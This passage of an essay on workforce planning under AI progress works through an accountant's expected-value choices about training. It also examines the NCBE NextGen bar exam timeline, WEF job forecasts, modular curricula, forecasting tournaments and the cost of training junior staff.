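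The accountant next estimates s for each kind of training. At the fastest of the three rates of improvement considered earlier, errors in audit workpapers would fall to 5 percent in August 2027, and the agent course would then lose its value. The accountant first gives this rate a 25 percent chance, then raises it to 30 percent because forecasts of test scores have usually been too low. The accountant also assumes a 40 percent chance that the course material will be out of date within a year. If the two risks are independent, the course has a 42 percent chance of keeping its value for a year (0.7 × 0.6), so s is about 0.93. The expected return is just under £5,000 on a cost of £4,000.

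That margin is too small to rely on. Suppose that a month of practice at work costs £500 in lost time and brings in £200 a month, half as much as the course. At the same s, practice returns about £2,700. Its profit is larger than the course's, and it costs an eighth as much. The accountant decides to practise, records each surprise, and times some jobs with and without an agent.

For the tax qualification, the accountant again uses a 30 percent chance of the fastest rate, at which agents would hardly need checking on tax work by January 2029. That makes s about 0.985 and the expected return about £38,000 on a cost of £24,000. The qualification breaks even at a 39 percent chance of losing its value by January 2029, and at 50 percent the accountant would expect to lose about £10,000. The decision therefore depends on whether the true chance is nearer to 30 or 50 percent, and forecasters are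 rarely that precise.

Taking one exam at a time makes the decision easier. If the seven exams cost the same, the first costs about £3,400. Suppose the results published by August 2027 show whether AI is improving at the fastest rate. In the 30 percent of cases where it is, the accountant stops and saves the remaining £20,600. Averaged over all cases, that saves about £6,200.

By that date, the best model's score on Surge AI's tax assignments would rise from 10.8 percent to about 14 percent at the slowest of the three rates, 17 percent at the middle rate and 50 percent at the fastest. The first two results are too close to tell apart, but a threshold of 30 percent separates both from the third. The accountant writes down the following rules before registering.

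| Evidence by August 2027 | Decision |
|---|---|
| The best model scores below 30 percent on the tax assignments | Pay for the next exam |
| It scores 30 percent or more | Pause after the first exam, and look for work that depends more on clients |
| Nobody has published new scores | Decide from the accountant's own test set |
| Agents produce at least 19 usable workpapers out of 20, in two reruns on different files | Stop practising routine checks |
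| An agent's succession plan needs no important correction | Reconsider the qualification at once |

The workpaper rule requires two reruns because an agent can get one good result by luck. An agent that is right 85 percent of the time would get at least 19 out of 20 workpapers right about 18 percent of the time, but would do so twice in a row only about 3 percent of the time. The accountant reruns the six main jobs every three months, and sooner if an important model comes out. The check on 20 workpapers can wait until an agent gets both of the original two right.

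So the accountant registers for one exam in May, doesn't buy the agent course, and spends part of January practising with agents at work. A new graduate could follow the same procedure and reach a different answer. If the qualification would bring in only £400 a month, because the graduate lacks the experience that employers want alongside it, registering pays off only if the chance of the qualification losing its value by January 2029 is below 26 percent. The accountant registered with an estimate of 30 percent, but a graduate with the same estimate would have reason to wait.

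## How can employers, universities and professional bodies plan training?

A university has to commit to its plans for longer than the accountant, who can stop after one tax exam. It must design a degree, get it approved and find staff before the first student arrives, and once it admits students to a three-year degree, it has to teach it to the end. Any near-term forecast that guided the design will have expired long before those students start work.

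Institutions can also change the future they are planning for. One accountant who gives up tax makes no difference to the supply of tax advisers, but a professional body that halves its training places because it expects AI to do the work could cause a shortage. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as an example of a forecast that influenced what it predicted. It began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving, then became a target because chip makers feared falling behind it.

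### How long it takes to change an exam

Most American states license lawyers using exams written by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). In July 2026, NCBE introduced a replacement called the NextGen exam. The dates below come from NCBE's magazine, *The Bar Examiner* (2025), and its *Implementation Timeline*.

| Date | Step | Time before the first exam |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | A task force begins a three-year study | 8 years 6 months |
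| August–September 2019 | More than 14,000 lawyers describe what new lawyers do | About 6 years 10 months |
| January 2021 | NCBE's board approves the recommendations | 5 years 6 months |
| May 2023 | NCBE publishes the final list of what the exam covers | 3 years 2 months |
| Autumn 2023 | The first students who can take the exam start law school | Nearly 3 years |
| July 2026 | First exam | – |
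| February 2028 | Last sitting of the old exam | – |

A 24-month forecast could have covered the first exam, in July 2026, only if someone had made it in July 2024 or later. NCBE had settled the exam's content 14 months before that, and by July 2024 the first students to take the exam had finished a year of law school. A body that began the same process in January 2027 would give its first exam in July 2035.

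Adding even one subject takes years. The decision to add family law came in October 2023 according to the magazine, or in the third quarter of 2024 according to NCBE's schedule. Students will first face questions on it in July 2028, so the addition will take between just under four years and nearly five.

Much of this time goes into making the exam fair. NCBE tried draft questions on small groups, then tested finished ones on large groups for two years. It also gave a full-length prototype to people who had just taken the old exam, to work out what the new passing score should be. Meanwhile, states had to change their rules and sometimes their laws. A candidate who fails can't practise, so NCBE needs good evidence that the exam tests what new lawyers have to know.

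The project began nearly five years before ChatGPT appeared, so its early design can't have been a response to generative AI, but some of it has aged well. The new exam relies less on memory and tests client management, negotiation and dispute resolution, according to National Law Review's *New Bar Exam Reflects Demands of Increasingly Complex Legal Industry*. It also tests legal research, which new lawyers may do much less of by the time today's first-year students qualify. NCBE's evidence on what new lawyers do is from 2019, and even a current survey couldn't show which tasks will disappear.

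### What the early changes have achieved

Critics thought even eight and a half years was too fast. In August 2025, JD Journal (2025) reported calls for a delay because several states were still settling the arrangements and law schools might not have time to adapt. The following July, Washington State called off its first sitting when it couldn't fix hardware and configuration problems at the site. Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, reports that 171 candidates took a makeup exam on 3 September and that the state offered others admission without an exam. Every big revision carries some risk of this kind of failure, though more time spent on the content would not have prevented this one.

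In pilot tests, participants found the new questions more relevant to their work than the old ones. It will take years to find out whether the exam selects better lawyers, because the first people to pass it have been in practice for a few months at most.

Other institutions have added training without changing the main qualification. In April 2026, AICPA and CIMA launched a programme for accountants that counts toward continuing education, so it needed no new exam. One of the few measured results from employers comes from Google's patent trial, in which only the senior lawyers seemed to learn from the AI drafting tool. A firm that relies on the same tool to train everyone may therefore be training only its senior staff.

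### The Future of Jobs forecasts

The World Economic Forum presents its Future of Jobs survey as a way for companies and governments to plan their workforces five years ahead. *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, from January 2025, is the fifth edition and the latest on the Forum's *Future of Jobs* page. For this edition, senior executives at 1,043 companies with more than 14 million employees in total answered 38 questions. The survey aimed at companies with at least 500 staff, so it leaves out small firms, where many accountants and lawyers work. The executives answered between May and September 2024, before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

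Employers expected 39 percent of workers' core skills to change by 2030, compared with 44 percent in the survey's 2023 edition. They expected skills in AI and big data to grow fastest, followed by cybersecurity and general technological literacy. Most of the survey's figures are the share of employers who expect a skill to matter more, so a skill that 90 percent expect to matter slightly more would rank above one that 60 percent expect to matter much more. The ranking doesn't show how much jobs that use a skill will pay or how many people already have it.

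Earlier editions included forecasts of how much work machines would do, and later surveys provide a rough check.

| Edition | Share done by machines at the time | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 | 34% in 2023 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 | 34% in 2023 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 | – |

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs 2018* counted working hours, whereas the later editions counted tasks, so the first row is less reliable than the second. In 2020, employers expected the automated share of tasks to rise by 14 percentage points in five years. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* found that it had risen by one point after three years. Employers overestimated automation in their own offices in the same years that forecasters underestimated AI test scores. Employers then lowered their expectations in early 2023, just as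 language models were beginning to improve quickly, so the forecast in the third row could prove too low.

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) also listed accountants and auditors among the roles that would become increasingly redundant by 2025. A university that cut accounting places in response would have been relying on the same employers who expected 47 percent.

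The skill predictions are harder to grade because the categories change and nobody measures how much a skill is used. The table compares what employers expected in 2018 with what employers said in the 2025 edition. Some of the 2018 expectations come from a list reproduced by the Malaysian university UTM (2019).

| Skill | Expected in 2018, for 2022 | Employers' view in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
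| Managing people | Decline | Talent management is among the ten fastest-growing skills |
| Using and monitoring technology | Decline | Technological literacy is the third fastest-growing |
| Programming | Sharp rise | Stable, with some employers expecting growth and others decline |
| Manual dexterity and endurance | Decline | Net decline expected |
| Analytical thinking | Rise | The most widely required core skill |

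Three of the five expectations look poor. The right-hand column is only opinion, though, so it shows that employers changed their minds but doesn't prove they were wrong about 2022. Analytical thinking has stayed near the top of the list for years, but it's so broad that training providers could claim to teach it in almost any course.

The evidence on AI in the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2025 is already out of date. The job site Indeed had GPT-4o rate its own ability to replace a person in more than 2,800 skills. GPT-4o rated its ability low or very low for 69 percent of them and gave none the highest rating. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test, and GPT-4o couldn't do the multi-step jobs that agents now do. The Forum concluded that employers should train people in advanced prompt-writing, a skill that was already losing its value.

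The survey is more useful for finding out what large employers plan to do soon, such as which courses they intend to buy. A university that wants to know which tasks AI will do in 2030 needs other evidence.

### A stable core and replaceable modules

An institution can rely less on forecasts by separating what changes slowly from what changes quickly. Rong, Mavlonova and colleagues make a similar division in *AI Skills Opportunity Map*, a guide from the Digital Education Council and Google's charity. They list six lasting human abilities, including industry knowledge and framing problems, and five skills in using AI, which they expect to keep changing.

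Suppose a university takes 18 months to approve a three-year degree and then keeps it for five annual intakes. The first students graduate four and a half years after planning began, and the last eight and a half years after. Now suppose the university moves everything about current AI systems into a module that takes three months to approve and that students take in their final six months. If it replaces the module every year, each class graduates at most nine months after planning for its module began, a period that a near-term forecast can easily cover.

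The core still depends on a forecast, though an easier one. The guide assumes that tasks will keep the same structure as AI improves, but firms can redesign jobs, and AI may come to frame problems well too. The university has to judge whether a subject such as what counts as audit evidence will still matter in eight years, but it doesn't have to predict which product will collect the evidence.

The guide also advises teachers to introduce AI only after students have a basic knowledge of their subject. The patent trial supports this, but the law students in Minnesota benefited from using AI early, which is evidence against applying the advice strictly. The guide further advises teachers to mark how students reason and correct errors as well as the final product. This seems safer, since a good final product no longer shows that the student could have produced it without AI.

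### Reviews that start when AI reaches a threshold

A fixed review date can come too late if AI improves suddenly. Sarma and colleagues suggest naming observable events in advance that would make planners reconsider, such as AI completing multi-week software projects alone. An accountancy body could do the same with the audit workpapers. A course in supervising agents might lose its value if agents reach 95 percent on them, and the best agent is now at 69 percent.

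The review has to start early enough for the new course to be ready. If the review starts when agents reach 85 percent, the time left to prepare the course depends on how fast AI is improving.

| Rate of improvement | Time from 85 to 95 percent |
|---|---|
| MIT study of written tasks | About 3 years |
| Twice the MIT rate | About 18 months |
| Remote Labor Index | About 5 months |

A module that takes three months to approve can be ready in time at all three rates. A degree that takes 18 months to approve could be ready just in time at the middle rate, but its first students would not graduate for another three years.

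Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single one of these events changed policy much. People disagree about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. It is therefore better for a threshold to trigger a meeting than the automatic removal of a module. A committee that wants to protect a popular course may still explain the result away. The organisation can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what the meeting must settle and by when.

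Sarma and colleagues think that planners of education and other labour policies can often wait for visible effects on jobs and wages. Waiting avoids mistakes like Hinton's, but it is slow. By June 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American payroll records showed a clear gap in young people's employment. A university that started redesigning a degree that month would produce the new degree's first graduates around the end of 2030. Waiting therefore works better for short courses than for degrees, although Sarma and colleagues accept that retraining programmes need to exist before the jobs go.

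### Planning for several futures

In scenario planning, an organisation describes several plausible futures and checks how well each plan would work in all of them. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) points to four scenarios for 2030 that combine changes in technology with changes in world politics. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI in this way, as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing how likely it is.

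An accountancy body could plan for three versions of 2030. In one, AI agents still make about as many mistakes as they do today. In another, they do routine work almost perfectly, but the law requires a qualified person to sign the accounts. In the third, they also advise clients as well as a senior partner does. A short course on how accounts go wrong is clearly useful in the first version, probably useful in the second and a small waste in the third. A new three-year qualification in supervising agents is worthwhile only in the first.

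Scenarios don't show how much to spend on each possibility, and a frightening one can justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues make the same objection to the common argument that preparing too little is always worse than preparing too much. A professional body still needs a rough probability for each scenario, even if it is a range such as 20 to 40 percent.

### Forecasting tournaments

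In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues proposed regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to twenty-four months ahead. They based the idea on a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Its organisers scored the same people repeatedly and so identified individuals and methods that did much better than simple baselines. Organisers of an AI tournament could compare machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets in the same way, then give more weight to those with the best records. Sarma and colleagues also want standard wording for questions, so that forecasts are easier to compare.

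A professional body could add questions that general forecasting sites have little reason to ask, such as how often agents will complete the 45 audit workpapers without an error by December 2027. It could also ask about its own decisions, such as whether dropping manual reconciliations from the first-year exam would lead fewer trainees to notice a planted mistake the following year. Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the result.

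It takes time to find out who forecasts AI well. A tournament that opens in January 2027 would have its first six-month results in July 2027 and its first two-year results in January 2029. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20 events an 80 percent chance each, about 16 should happen, but luck could easily make it 14 or 18. Forecasts about AI also tend to be wrong together, since one new model can settle many questions, so 20 related questions provide less evidence than 20 independent ones. The first rounds would be most useful for exposing large errors, like those on the MATH benchmark in 2022. Sarma and colleagues add that skill on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones, so a good tournament record is better evidence for planning next year's module than for planning a degree.

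### The cost of revising and the cost of falling behind

Revising a course too often can waste as much money as teaching old material. Suppose each revision costs R, and the course loses c in value for every year it ages. If the institution revises it every T years, its average age is T/2, and the total cost per year is:

cost = R/T + c × T/2

The combined cost of revising a course and letting it go out of date is lowest when the course is revised every T = √(2R/c) years, where R is the cost of one revision and c is the amount by which the course's annual value falls for each year since it was last revised. For example, suppose a module on AI agents is worth £100,000 a year to its students when new, loses £40,000 of that annual value for each year of age, and costs £20,000 to revise. With these invented figures, the best interval between revisions is one year.

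| Time between revisions | Cost of revising, per year | Value lost through age, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £80,000 | £5,000 | £85,000 |
| 1 year | £20,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| 2 years | £10,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 |

In this example, revising every three months is much worse than revising every two years. Because of the square root, a core subject that costs as much to revise but goes out of date sixteen times more slowly needs revising every four years. If AI starts to improve four times as fast, the module needs revising twice as often.

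For a licensing exam, R is very large. It includes years of testing, new textbooks, teacher retraining and occasional failures like Washington's. NCBE is also running its old and new exams side by side for a year and a half. Frequent changes would make it harder for employers to compare people who qualified in different years. It therefore makes sense for a professional body to keep fast-changing material out of the main exam and cover it in required short courses after qualification, as many professions already do for changes in the law.

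### Who pays to train juniors

Trainees have traditionally offset part of the cost of their training by doing routine work. Suppose a trainee accountant costs a firm £45,000 a year in pay and supervision and does routine work worth £40,000. The net cost to the firm is £5,000 a year, or £15,000 over a three-year training contract. If AI can do 60 percent of that work for almost nothing, the trainee adds only £16,000 a year, and the net cost rises to £29,000 a year, or £87,000 over the contract.

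If a qualified accountant then earns the firm £30,000 a year more than they cost, the firm needs nearly three years after they qualify to recover the cost of the new training, whereas it recovered the cost of the old training within six months. A rival that trains nobody can avoid the £87,000 and hire the newly qualified accountant by offering a little more money. Each firm has a reason to hire experienced people and leave training to others, but if they all do so, experienced people eventually run out.

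In the World Economic Forum's *Workforce strategies*, 63 percent of employers named skill gaps as a barrier to changing their business, more than named any other. In the 2020 survey, 94 percent expected staff to pick up new skills on the job, up from 65 percent in 2018, but AI is taking over the routine tasks on which beginners learn. When employers do pay for training, it may not go to those who need it most. In 2018, 54 percent planned to concentrate on employees in key roles, and 33 percent on those whose jobs were most at risk.

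Trainees could accept lower pay in return for training, although those who find jobs in occupations exposed to AI still earn about the same base pay as before. Many couldn't afford a large cut. A contract that makes them repay the firm if they leave early protects the employer, but young trainees then bear the risk that their new skill may lose its value. Rong and colleagues want universities to create other ways for students to build early expertise, by working on real problems and checking AI's output. That would move much of the cost to students and taxpayers. Teachers could reduce the cost by using old client files with known mistakes, which need less supervision than live work.

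The profession could also share the cost. Every firm would pay a levy in proportion to its size, and firms that train juniors would get money back, so a rival could no longer save money by training nobody. Someone would then have to decide how many juniors to fund, which depends on how many experienced accountants the profession will need in the 2030s. Estimates will be poor, but the profession can correct an overestimate faster than an underestimate. It can cut the number of new places within a year if agents turn out to need little checking. If it stops training for three years and then finds that it still needs people, the replacements will take at least another three years to qualify and longer to become experts.
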